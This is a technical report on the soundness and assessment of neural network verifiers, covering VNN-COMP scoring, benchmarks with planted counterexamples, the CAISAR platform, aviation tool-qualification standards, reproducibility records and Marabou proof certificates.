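The burden of proof works well for Invalid answers, but the competition never checks the proof behind a Valid answer. It counts a Valid answer as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample.

SobolBox runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and returns Valid if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, because the true extremes may lie further out. Yet in 2025, with no tolerance, the competition accepted 1,122 Valid answers from SobolBox and 1,074 from PyRAT. Most of SobolBox's answers may well have been right, but they were not proofs. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A platform that connects to such tools should label these answers differently from proven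 ones.

A benchmark with no false properties cannot expose this kind of error. When the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, it removed the cases in which an attack found a counterexample. A program that always printed "Valid" would do extremely well on the remaining cases, and the team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound provers. For this reason, the team kept false properties in about 18% of the cases in another image benchmark, CIFAR100.

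The same team's SoundnessBench goes further by hiding counterexamples. Its 60 cases use two networks made of ordinary layers, and some of the properties are false by design. The violating inputs are hard to find with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, which repeatedly moves an input toward a violation. Because the designers planted these inputs, they know a property is false even when the attack finds no counterexample.

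SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, has known answers for all 100 of its cases. Each case starts as a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Half the formulas have a solution. Manino turns each formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

One way to do this uses a ReLU for each clause. For "a or b or not c", the ReLU computes max(0, c − a − b). If every variable is 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. But a prover could cheat by setting every variable to 0.5. The ReLU above would then give max(0, −0.5) = 0, and so would any other clause with three variables. The second output prevents this by adding up, for each variable x,

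max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Rounding causes few disputes with this encoding. If the formula has no solution, inputs very close to 0 or 1 leave the first output near 0, far below the required 1.

Known answers are useful only if the scoring uses them, which Ladner and colleagues still list as something to explore. So a tool that wrongly answers Valid on a problem with a hidden counterexample is apparently not penalized if no other tool finds the counterexample. A longer-term aim is to require proof certificates, which would make Valid answers checkable.

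Another way to catch unsound provers is to check their intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every intermediate number falls within the range it has calculated. In the tiny network at (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, h₁ can reach 1.2. If a bug put the upper limit at 1.1, the input (0.7, 0.5) would expose it, even if the final verdict were right. This check requires access to the prover's internal ranges, which CAISAR does not collect.

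### What agreement proves

One proof from a sound prover is enough to show that a property is Valid, so a second prover's agreement is useful only because a prover might be wrong.

Suppose that 10% of the properties that users check are false, that a prover wrongly returns Valid for 1% of the false ones, and that it always proves the true ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works. After one Valid, the probability that the property is false is

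(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9)

or about 1 in 900. A second prover with the same error rate and completely independent errors would be wrong on the same false property only 1% of the time. After two Valid answers, the probability falls to about 1 in 90,000.

Now suppose that half of each prover's errors come from a cause that affects both. The chance that both are wrong about a false property is then about 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and the final probability is about 1 in 1,800. The second prover halves the risk instead of dividing it by 100. Adding more provers would hardly help, because the shared cause would affect them all.

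On a platform, the most obvious source of shared errors is the translation. Every prover that CAISAR runs depends on the same interpreter and, if a goal needs graph editing, on the same edited network. The same printer also writes the queries for nnenum and α,β-CROWN. If the specification is wrong or the interpreter drops a condition, all the provers can correctly prove the wrong property.

Provers can also agree on a wrong verdict because they all treat floating-point arithmetic as real arithmetic. Suppose a program takes x, adds 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000. Over real numbers, the result is x, so a prover can show that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x lies between 1 and 2. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x changes nothing after rounding and the program returns 0. Provers that reason over real numbers would all agree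 on Valid, even though the deployed program violates the property for every x in that range.

An ordinary test would catch this extreme example. Errors in real networks are usually much smaller and matter mainly when a property holds by a narrow margin. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point rounding, but their 2026 description limits this to CPUs, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year. A user who needs this protection should therefore check the hardware settings as well as which prover is used.

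Provers also share code and ideas. SuperSimple calculates its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on, so a bug in that library could affect both. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck can all use Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Vibecheck and nnenum come from one group at Stony Brook University, and NNV and n2v come from one at Vanderbilt. Even separately written programs may contain the same mistake if their developers followed the same paper or misread the same ONNX operator.

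Nobody appears to have measured how strongly the errors of neural network provers are correlated, so there is no basis for multiplying their error rates. Some tools for ordinary software give a confidence score instead. Correnson and Signoles mention that Eve, a verification environment for the Eiffel programming language, computes a score for each property without assuming that its tools are correct. Such a score may help a developer decide what to examine next, but its reliability depends on the assumptions used to compute it.

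Users can still make agreement more informative by choosing provers with different methods, such as PyRAT and Marabou, and by checking some queries without CAISAR. For example, they could write a few of the queries by hand in VNN-LIB, or generate them with Vehicle, and run them directly on the original network. If the answers differ from CAISAR's, there is an error somewhere. Detecting errors is probably the main benefit of using several provers. A conflict such as the one on property 10 shows that at least one answer, or the query behind it, is wrong, while agreement adds an unknown amount of confidence.

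## What industrial programmes and certification standards ask of formal evidence

Disagreements between provers help a developer find errors. But an assessor, the person or body that judges whether the evidence for a system meets a standard, must decide whether to rely on a verdict at all. Three French research programmes have supported CAISAR, and their publications show how much of its industrial evidence an outsider can examine.

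### The programmes behind CAISAR

Confiance.ai started in 2021 with money from France 2030, a government investment plan, and was due to end in late 2024. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the programme had nearly fifty partners, including 13 founding members such as Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and CEA. They wanted a common method, with tools, for building trustworthy AI into critical products. In March 2024 they opened the method and its open-source components to other companies and researchers.

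The best-known case involving CAISAR is Renault's weld inspection. A camera on the production line photographs each weld, and a classifier labels it OK or KO (defective). IRT SystemX explains that Renault already knew the system was feasible, but quality managers hesitated to use it at stations where an operator checked the welds. The partners therefore evaluated its robustness, explainability and monitoring.

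CEA-List names this case as a use of CAISAR but does not state the property, prover or verdict. IRT SystemX gives no figures for it and does not mention CAISAR. More detail is available about AIMOS, a testing tool that CAISAR can call. CEA-List used AIMOS to compare several models on low-quality photographs of rear-axle welds, but this was testing rather than proof. Renault's task has since become a competition, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, so outsiders can find out what the network had to do, but not whether CAISAR proved anything about it.

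DeepGreen began in 2023 and is also part of France 2030. CEA-List's *Compressorn* (2025) describes it as a group of around 20 French partners, led by CEA, that develops AI for small, low-power devices. Its main product is Eclipse Aidge, an open-source platform for designing and deploying neural networks for these devices. Alberti and colleagues mention DeepGreen among the industrial settings where they have used CAISAR, but publish no results from it.

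CAISAR could be useful to DeepGreen because engineers often compress a network to fit it on a small device, and a proof about the original does not cover the compressed version. Users can write a CAISAR goal that compares the two versions, but the provers timed out on the published example. DeepGreen would therefore need easier cases or better provers.

SAIF (Safe AI through Formal Methods) is a research project without industrial partners. SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023) lists seven teams from CEA-List, Inria and French universities, coordinated by Caterina Urban. The teams want to use formal methods to specify, design and validate systems based on machine learning, including recurrent and graph networks. CAISAR's role is clearer in SAIF than in the other programmes. Chihani (2023), in *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, presents it as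 the starting point for the project's task of building an open, unifying verification framework. The project was still active in April 2026, when its members met at CEA-List.

CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* criticises the usual benchmarks as far from what industrial users need. The confidential cases may well be closer, but CAISAR's public evidence still consists of ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and small examples.

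### A published case from aviation

In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace completed ForMuLA, a study of formal methods for machine learning that did not use CAISAR. Its main example, an industrial case that outsiders can examine, is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

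Collins Aerospace (2023) checked the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. A monotonicity requirement might be that estimated life must not rise when a measure of wear rises and everything else stays the same. The company also contributed the case to VNN-COMP, so anyone can run a prover on the competition's networks and queries, but they cannot tell from those files whether the queries cover everything a maintenance engineer needs.

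EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several objectives in its machine learning guidance. It also says that the tools need to scale better, and it recommends no specific tool. Its study therefore supports formal evidence in principle, but gives an assessor no reason to accept a Valid result from one prover rather than another.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the international standard that deals most directly with these proofs, and its second part covers formal methods. It is for developers who have to assess a network's robustness and describes four types of property. The table illustrates them with the tiny network from the first section, near the input (0.6, 0.4).

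| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the inputs change | A wins as long as each input changes by less than 0.175 |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the inputs change | Changing x₂ by 0.1 changes A's lead by 0.2 |
| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most | x₂ ranks above x₁, which has no effect on A's lead here |
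| Reachability | Whether a system can reach certain states in its environment | Whether the car in Vehicle's example can leave the road |

Stability corresponds to local robustness. ISO/IEC allows a closed question ("is the variation under this threshold?") or an open one ("what is the largest stable domain?"). Provers answer closed questions, but a user can approximate the answer to the open one by running a prover at different distances. For the tiny network, a prover would return Valid for a distance of 0.1, Invalid for 0.2 and Valid for 0.15, and further runs would converge on 0.175. Reachability is harder for a platform like CAISAR because it usually depends on many runs of the network and on the physical behaviour of its surroundings.

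The standard's methods include solvers such as Marabou, abstract interpretation as in PyRAT, reachability analysis, and model checking, which explores a system's possible states.

The standard first requires developers to document the network's domain, the set of inputs for which it is meant to work. They must define the domain by clear attributes and should bound these attributes in the specification. For a face detector, the attributes might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a minimum visible share of 70% of the face. A 2022 draft said only that a domain needs clear attributes "to be of practical use", but the published text makes them compulsory. Developers who want to prove that the network still performs well with noisy inputs must also express a stability property, not just state that the network "is robust".

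Even the standard's own terms need careful reading. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, but a note adds that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative. The note contradicts the definition, although the 2022 draft stated the relationship correctly. "Robustness" is also ambiguous. In airborne software it usually refers to the response to abnormal inputs, and Collins Aerospace applies it to inputs near the boundary of the intended operating conditions. An aviation assessor could therefore misread a proof of local robustness around 100 ordinary images unless the property is written as a formula.

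### Formal proofs and tool qualification in aviation

For conventional airborne software, manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, a standard that sets objectives for requirements, code, reviews and tests. Its supplement DO-333 explains when a formal proof can meet some of these objectives. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the applicant must justify that the method is sound and state and justify every assumption. ONNX's semantics is informal, which makes the first condition hard to meet. If a prover treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, the applicant has to justify that assumption.

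The finished system still needs testing because a proof that a network meets a requirement may not cover faults in the compiler or processor. Collins Aerospace (2019) gives a realistic answer to whether formal methods can eliminate testing: "Some, but not all".

DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for a particular use. An applicant has to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious the result could be.

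Suppose a test plan for ACAS Xu property 1 contains 10,000 simulated encounters. If the engineers run them all and use a prover as an extra check, the prover needs no qualification, because a wrong Valid verdict removes no tests from the plan. If they cancel the simulations because the prover returned Valid, they have to qualify the prover, because a violation it missed could reach the aircraft. If they also use that verdict to drop a separate check on the software that monitors the network's advice, two safeguards depend on one tool, and for the most critical software the engineers need stronger evidence.

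DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effect would be minor. (Level E has no safety effect.) It grades tools from TQL-1, the most demanding qualification level, to TQL-5:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
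| Miss an error, when it replaces only the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A prover belongs in one of the two lower rows because it does not change the network installed on the aircraft. This helps applicants who want to use a research tool. For TQL-5, they must define what the tool has to do in their project and show that it does so in the environment where they run it, but they do not need the developers' internal design records.

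### The new aviation standards

Under DO-178C, engineers trace code back to requirements. They cannot do this for a neural network's weights, which come from training rather than from a designer's decisions. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has therefore been working since 2019 on a machine learning standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

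The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to resolve. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including a document on use cases, should follow in June 2027.

In the 2025 draft, the standard's first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, so applicants cannot use it for a function that an analysis of possible failures puts at level A or B. This may well exclude systems such as collision avoidance, a common example in the field.

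The draft groups one or more models and the data processing they need to run into a single unit called a machine learning constituent. For ACAS Xu, this would include the code that converts feet and radians to the network's scale. Even a perfect proof about the ONNX file alone would therefore cover only part of the unit that the assessor has to judge.

EASA is writing rules at the same time. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency issued a new version of its concept paper, which gives guidance ahead of the rules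 and now covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

EASA's approach to machine learning, "learning assurance", covers requirements, data, training and verification of the trained model. A Valid verdict could support the step that verifies the learning process, but it would not show that the training data were suitable or that the requirement was the right one.

Applicants have no final aviation standard for qualifying a neural network prover. Until one appears, the principles of DO-330 are the most useful guide.

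### Which links need qualification

When CAISAR runs a prover, a false Valid can come from any of these links:

| Link | Example of an error that could produce a false Valid |
|---|---|
| Interpreter | It drops part of the requirement |
| Graph editor | It builds a network that differs from the original |
| Printer | It turns "equal to 0" into a condition that no input satisfies |
| Prover | It misses a counterexample |
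| Driver and merging code | They read Unknown as Valid, or skip one of eight queries |

If a verdict replaces a required check, qualifying the prover alone is not enough. The applicant could qualify each link in the chain separately or qualify the whole chain as one tool. Qualifying the whole chain seems more practical, since the assessor cares about the step from a written goal to a verdict. Qualification would then cover one version of CAISAR, one version of the prover and a fixed set of options. Switching from nnenum to PyRAT would require new evidence, although the tests of the interpreter might still apply.

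The graph editor can belong in a different row of the DO-178C table, depending on how its output is used. When it creates a network only for the proof, it can hide an error but cannot introduce one into the product. If a company used CAISAR to convert a support vector machine to ONNX and then installed that file, a conversion error would become part of the product. At level C, the tool qualification requirement would then rise from TQL-5 to TQL-3.

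Marabou's Python interface shows why tests should cover the whole chain. Its false counterexamples on the edited ACAS Xu networks waste time but do not by themselves let an unsafe network pass. However, if they came from a mistake in reading the network, the same mistake could hide a real violation of another property, and tests of the solver alone would not reveal the mistake.

An applicant can start by testing the prover on problems with known answers, but a small test set is weak evidence that the prover is sound. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 50 false properties. A prover that wrongly returned Valid on 6% of such properties would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 50 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The applicant would also need a mathematical argument that the method is sound, and tests that resemble the actual network and property.

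Checking a tool's output may be easier than qualifying the tool. Engineers can replay a counterexample, but for a Valid verdict they would need a proof certificate, which records the steps of the proof. The applicant could then qualify the certificate checker, a simpler program, instead of the prover. The interpreter, editor and printer would still need justification, because an error in any of them could lead to a certificate that correctly proves the wrong query.

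### Five requirements for the evidence

The standards and drafts differ in scope, but an assessor can derive five practical tests from them:

1. The evidence identifies the model. Hashes of the model files match the installed versions, and the record includes any code that rescales the inputs or outputs.
2. An engineer who did not write the property can read it, state its limits in physical units and give at least one realistic input to which it applies.
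3. The applicant lists every tool that could cause a false Valid, says which check its result replaces, and supplies evidence in proportion.
4. Another person can repeat the run from the recorded files, command, software versions, hardware and time limit, and get the same verdict.
5. Someone can check the result without trusting the prover that produced it, by replaying a counterexample on the deployed software or by checking a proof certificate with a separate program.

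## What an assessor can re-run and check

The last two requirements concern what an assessor can do with the evidence. An assessor who receives a Valid verdict can rerun the same software, see whether other software gives the same verdict, or check a proof certificate. Rerunning the software shows that the applicant reported the verdict correctly and did not leave out an important setting, but it repeats every bug. Other software can expose bugs it does not share. By checking a certificate, the assessor can accept a proof even from an untrusted prover. CAISAR makes it fairly easy to repeat a run, but it does not yet handle certificates.

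### Installing the same software

A verdict can change with the software even when the property and network stay the same. In an early version of CAISAR's tutorial, Marabou timed out after ten minutes on ACAS Xu property 1 for the first network. In later experiments by Alberti and colleagues, Marabou's Python interface, maraboupy, proved the property in less than six seconds. By then Marabou had reached version 2.0, CAISAR called it differently, and the machine was probably different. Someone who knew only the property, the network and the prover's name could therefore get either result.

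CAISAR's notation has also changed. The early tutorial applies a network with `nn_apply x0 x1 x2 x3 x4`, while current specifications use `f @@ x`. An old specification may therefore need an old version of CAISAR.

There are several ways to install CAISAR, and some pin software versions more exactly than others. The OCaml package manager, opam, installs a release and the libraries it needs, but CAISAR's package file gives only minimum versions for those libraries, such as Why3 1.7.0 or later. Two people who install the same release a year apart can therefore get different versions of Why3, which runs the provers and interprets their output. They also have to install the provers themselves.

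A Docker image is a snapshot of a whole software environment, so it avoids this problem as long as everyone uses the same image. In their installation guide, Girard-Satabin and colleagues tell users to download `laiser/caisar:pub`. Here `pub` is a tag, which the developers can move to a newer image at any time. An assessor should ask for the image's digest, a hash that identifies one particular image, or for a copy of the image itself.

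Nix is a package manager that identifies sources and dependencies by hashes, so people who start from the same description should build the same software. CAISAR has supported Nix since version 1.0, and its Docker image has used the Nix environment since version 3.0 (CAISAR release notes, 2025). Alberti and colleagues also mention an experimental Nix distribution that includes Marabou and the provers written in Python. That distribution is probably the best starting point for an applicant, because it covers provers as well as the platform.

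### What to record

Even with identical software, the assessor has to know what to run. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* gives the command for each ACAS Xu result. This is a shortened version for property 1 and nnenum:

```
caisar verify acasxu.why -D model_filename:ACAS_1_1.onnx
  -t 120s -m 8GB --goal :P1 --prover nnenum
```

The command sets the goal, the prover, and the time and memory limits, but identifies the specification and the network only by name. CAISAR's output contains less. In the early tutorial, it is a single line, `Goal P1_1_1: Valid`, which omits both the prover and the network file.

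The JSON interface makes records easier to keep, because a script can save each request and reply as a file. CAISAR regenerates the schemas that define these files at every build, so a record should include the schema too. The reply may contain little information, however. In an older version of the result type on the Frama-C server, each result has a goal identifier, the prover's answer and optional additional information, but no field for a hash, prover version, running time or machine description.

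Roy and colleagues stress that every verification task should come with its ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes leave out. The ONNX operator-set version is part of the model file, so a hash of the file covers it. When CAISAR edits a network, it writes the result with operator set 13, whatever the original used, so the record should include both the original and the edited file.

The prover's version number may not be precise enough to identify the code that ran. CAISAR's early configuration for PyRAT reads a number made of digits and dots, and lists 1.1 as the supported version. Two development versions can share such a number, and so can an original program and a patched copy. Ladner and colleagues instead list a commit, which identifies one state of the source code, for almost every tool at VNN-COMP 2026.

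The table shows what a complete record needs and how much of it CAISAR keeps, judging by the older result type and the documented options.

| Item | Reason to record it | What CAISAR keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the WhyML, ONNX and CSV files | Someone can replace a file without renaming it | File names |
| Constants set with `--define` | They can change the property | Nothing beyond the command or JSON request |
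| ONNX operator set | An operator's definition can change | The number inside each ONNX file |
| Versions of CAISAR and Why3 | The translation and the reading of results can change | Nothing in the result, though Nix can fix both |
| Prover's commit and patches | Version numbers can be ambiguous | The version number, in the configuration |
| Prover's options | Users can edit a named configuration | The command template, in the configuration |
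| Time and memory limits | They decide between Valid and Timeout | Nothing beyond the command or JSON request |
| Processor, graphics card and number of threads | They affect speed and rounding | Nothing |
| Query and edited network | They are what the prover received | Both, if the user requests them |
| Verdict | | The verdict for each goal |

Users have to request the query and the edited network before the run, using the logging option `--ltag` and `--onnx-out-dir`. Someone who forgets has to run CAISAR again and trust that it produces the same files.

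A short script could calculate the hashes, save the command and copy the configuration file. Vehicle's proof cache already stores hashes of the specification, networks and datasets, and CAISAR could do the same without changing its language or provers.

### The CAISAR artifact

*Artifact for CAV submission 169* documents the results reviewers should expect. The archive is only 262 kB, but the artifact needs about 35 GB of disk space. The archive contains a Dockerfile, a recipe for building the software, and the build downloads large machine learning libraries from the internet. The build takes 15 to 20 minutes on a fast laptop from 2024.

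The published SHA-256 hash covers the recipe but not everything the recipe downloads. If a website removes a library, the build can fail. If the recipe does not fix a library's version, a later build can produce different software. Archiving the finished Docker image would avoid both problems, but the file would be much larger.

The build also applies the two patches to Marabou and nnenum. An assessor who installed the unpatched versions might get different results on the edited networks, or none.

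The ACAS Xu script runs each combination once and should take about two hours. The published times add up to about two and a half hours, and maraboupy accounts for more than three-quarters of that. Property 8 alone takes maraboupy about an hour. The remaining experiments need about another hour. Reviewers can shorten the time limit, but then they may get Timeout where the paper has Valid.

The documentation is wrong to state that provers should not disagree about any property. The same page lists Invalid as the expected maraboupy result on properties 4, 5 and 9 in physical units, where nnenum returns Valid. The table in the submitted paper also contains the conflict on normalised property 10. A reviewer who reproduced the published results exactly would have to conclude from the documentation that something had gone wrong.

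The iFM version of the paper acknowledges a conflict on property 10 and cites a newer archive. An assessor should check that the archive and the table come from the same version of the work.

The artifact's check of graph editing is weak. A script produces an edited network, and reviewers open it next to the original in Netron, a program that displays ONNX graphs. They can see that CAISAR has added nodes, but not whether the new graph computes the right function. Comparing the two networks' outputs on a few thousand inputs would be a better test.

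### What a badge means

iFM, the conference that published the final version, has a formal procedure for evaluating artifacts. Under iFM 2025's *Call for Artifacts* (2025), submission is optional and at least three reviewers try out each archive. The "Available" badge requires permanent public access, and a program with instructions for running one problem is enough. For "Functional", reviewers should be able to reproduce the paper's experiments in the environment that the authors supply. For "Reusable", the archive must also explain how to reproduce the work outside that environment, and preferably how to use the tool for another purpose.

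A Reusable badge is a sign that outside reviewers managed to install and run the software, but it does not mean that the verdicts are correct. An archive that reliably produces maraboupy's false counterexamples would still deserve the badge, because the reviewers would have reproduced the experiment.

The conference also asks that experiments take no more than eight hours on two threads. This limit suits reviewers, but an industrial proof could easily take longer. For longer experiments, authors must supply the full set of log files and a smaller set that reviewers can reproduce. Similarly, if an assessor does not have days of computing time, an applicant could supply every log and let the assessor choose which goals to run again.

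### Licences

CAISAR has an open licence (LGPL 2.1), so an assessor can read, change and archive its source code. PyRAT is closed source, so an assessor cannot examine how it handles rounding, even though that handling is one of the main reasons for choosing it. CEA offers a free academic licence to use PyRAT for research, but this may not cover an assessor who works for a company or a certification body.

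Some provers depend on commercial software. α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB. Gurobi is optional for nnenum and, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), for Marabou.

Licences also matter over time, because an aircraft can stay in service for decades and an investigator may want to repeat a proof long after a licence has expired. The simplest precaution is to obtain each important verdict from at least one prover that anyone may run and archive. nnenum is such a prover, and it settled all ten normalised ACAS Xu properties. If only PyRAT can handle a network, the applicant would have to arrange access with CEA.

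### Getting the verdict from other tools

In 2026 the organisers of VNN-COMP published their evaluation platform. Renting Amazon machines to test every team's software had become expensive, so teams can now run the tests on their own servers first. The platform runs the benchmarks in Docker the same way as on Amazon's machines. Each team supplies scripts that install its tool and run it on an instance (a network, a query and a time limit).

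An assessor could use this platform to check a result from CAISAR. The applicant would supply the VNN-LIB query and any edited network, and the assessor would add them as a new instance and run another prover on it, such as α,β-CROWN. The second verdict would not depend on the original prover or on the CAISAR code that starts provers and reads their output, but it would still depend on CAISAR's translation unless someone wrote the query independently.

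Re-running the tools is practical for small problems. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances and a total time limit of six hours, so one tool can finish it overnight. All 3,618 instances would take each tool up to 147.5 hours, or about six days.

Hardware is harder to match than software. Teams in 2026 could choose between three types of machine at the same price:

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics card | Tools that used it |
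|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |

nnenum used the machine with 64 processors, while PyRAT and α,β-CROWN used the one with the A10G card. On an ordinary office computer, any of the three could time out on problems that it solved in the competition.

PyRAT proved the normalised form of ACAS Xu property 6 in about 152 seconds, using two queries with a limit of 120 seconds each. At least one query must have taken about 70 seconds, even allowing for startup time. On a machine half as fast, that query would need about 140 seconds, and the verdict would change from Valid to Timeout.

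An assessor should run the query again with a much longer time limit rather than treat this as a contradiction. Only a change from Valid to Invalid is a contradiction.

Start-up time also affects the measured times. PyRAT's timeouts in CAISAR's experiment lasted 126 seconds instead of 120, and maraboupy's lasted 123. The competition's organisers measure this delay on trivial networks and adjust the time limits so that tools don't lose points for loading slowly. A company that compares provers through CAISAR could make the same correction, since most of nnenum's four-second results probably consist largely of loading time.

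### Why certificates are needed

Tools that agree may share an error, and the assessor doesn't know how likely that is. Reviewing a prover's source code is rarely realistic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature prover as a complex library for several platforms and considers it nearly infeasible to verify one directly.

Recent tools may be even harder to review. Vibecheck came second at VNN-COMP 2026, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It made no known errors in the competition, but an assessor could not ask a programmer to explain each design decision. If the prover produced certificates, the assessor could check its results without knowing how it works or who wrote it.

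Counterexamples already make Invalid verdicts easy to check. For a Valid verdict, the prover has to supply a proof that no counterexample exists.

### What Marabou records

The proof-producing version of Marabou records a proof tree whose root is the whole query. The tree branches wherever Marabou splits a ReLU into two cases, and each leaf is a case that Marabou has ruled out with linear arithmetic.

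The tiny network gives a small example. Take the point (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.15, so that x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.75 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.55. A counterexample would need A ≤ B. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so the first ReLU returns it unchanged, which gives

A − x₁ − x₂ = 0

The other ReLU receives x₁ − x₂, which can be positive or negative in this square. The tree therefore has two leaves.

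**Leaf with x₁ ≥ x₂.** The ReLU returns x₁ − x₂, so B − x₁ + x₂ − 0.45 = 0. Subtracting this from the equation for A gives

A − B − 2x₂ + 0.45 = 0

But A − B is at most 0 and x₂ is at least 0.25, so the left-hand side is at most 0 − 0.5 + 0.45 = −0.05 and cannot equal 0.

**Leaf with x₁ ≤ x₂.** The ReLU returns 0, so B − 0.45 = 0. The same subtraction gives

A − B − x₁ − x₂ + 0.45 = 0

This time the left-hand side is at most 0 − 0.45 − 0.25 + 0.45 = −0.25, which is again a contradiction.

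For each leaf, the certificate has to contain only the numbers by which to multiply the equations before adding them, here 1 and −1. The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear equations and inequalities, guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the linear conditions contradict each other. An assessor can use them with only multiplication and addition, even if finding them took a long search.

Marabou also derives tighter bounds during its search, and later steps may rely on them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains how the proof justifies each new bound with a lemma. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. A list of multipliers proves the bound on the output, and a rule about ReLUs then gives the bound on the input.

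### How a checker tests the proof

The checker goes through the tree from the root and does not need to repeat Marabou's search:

1. At each branch, it confirms that the two cases cover every possibility for the same ReLU.
2. For each lemma, it confirms the starting bound from the multipliers, applies the rule and updates the bound.
3. At each leaf, it multiplies and adds the equations, then confirms that the bounds make the total differ from 0.

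The proof fails if any leaf fails. In the example, a certificate without the leaf for x₁ ≤ x₂ would leave part of the square unproved, and the checker would reject it at the branch.

The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou has one built in, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. If the total at a leaf can reach exactly 0, there is no contradiction, but a rounding error could turn that 0 into a tiny negative number, and the checker might accept a false proof. A margin such as −0.05 is safe from this, but a property that only just holds may not have one that large.

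*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a checker that calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding and keeps the result from depending on the solver's numerical tolerances. The paper proves that the time to check one list of multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients in the equations and the length of the fractions.

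Researchers have also built a certified checker for Marabou's proofs, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes as the first for neural network verification. "Certified" here means that the checker itself has been formally proved correct, not that an aviation authority has certified it, although such a proof could help an applicant qualify the checker as a tool.

Another way to gain trust is to use a format that other checkers can read. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, an established format for SMT proofs. Marabou stores multipliers only for the equations and lets the checker work out which bounds to use. Alethe needs multipliers for the bounds too. At the leaf with x₁ ≥ x₂, the translation would add B − A ≥ 0 once and x₂ − 0.25 ≥ 0 twice:

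(A − B − 2x₂ + 0.45) + (B − A) + 2(x₂ − 0.25) = −0.05

All the variables cancel, leaving a total of −0.05. But the first bracket equals 0 and the other terms are at least 0, so the total should be at least 0. A checker can confirm this contradiction without any information about neural networks.

### The size of a proof

Each step takes little computation, but there can be very many steps. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Storing the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

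A rough calculation for ACAS Xu gives an idea of proof size. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five outputs, so it has at least 305 equations. A leaf of the proof tree that stores one 8-byte multiplier per equation takes about 2.4 kB. If Marabou had to split fully on just 20 of the 300 ReLUs, the tree would have about a million leaves and take up about 2.6 GB. Exact fractions would need more space, but many multipliers are zero and don't have to be stored. In a worked example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, six of the seven numbers in a list are zero.

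Much of the research in 2025 therefore tried to make proofs smaller. One approach removes lemmas that no later step uses. Another is abstraction, where the prover verifies a simpler network in place of the original. The certificate must then also show that the result holds for the original.

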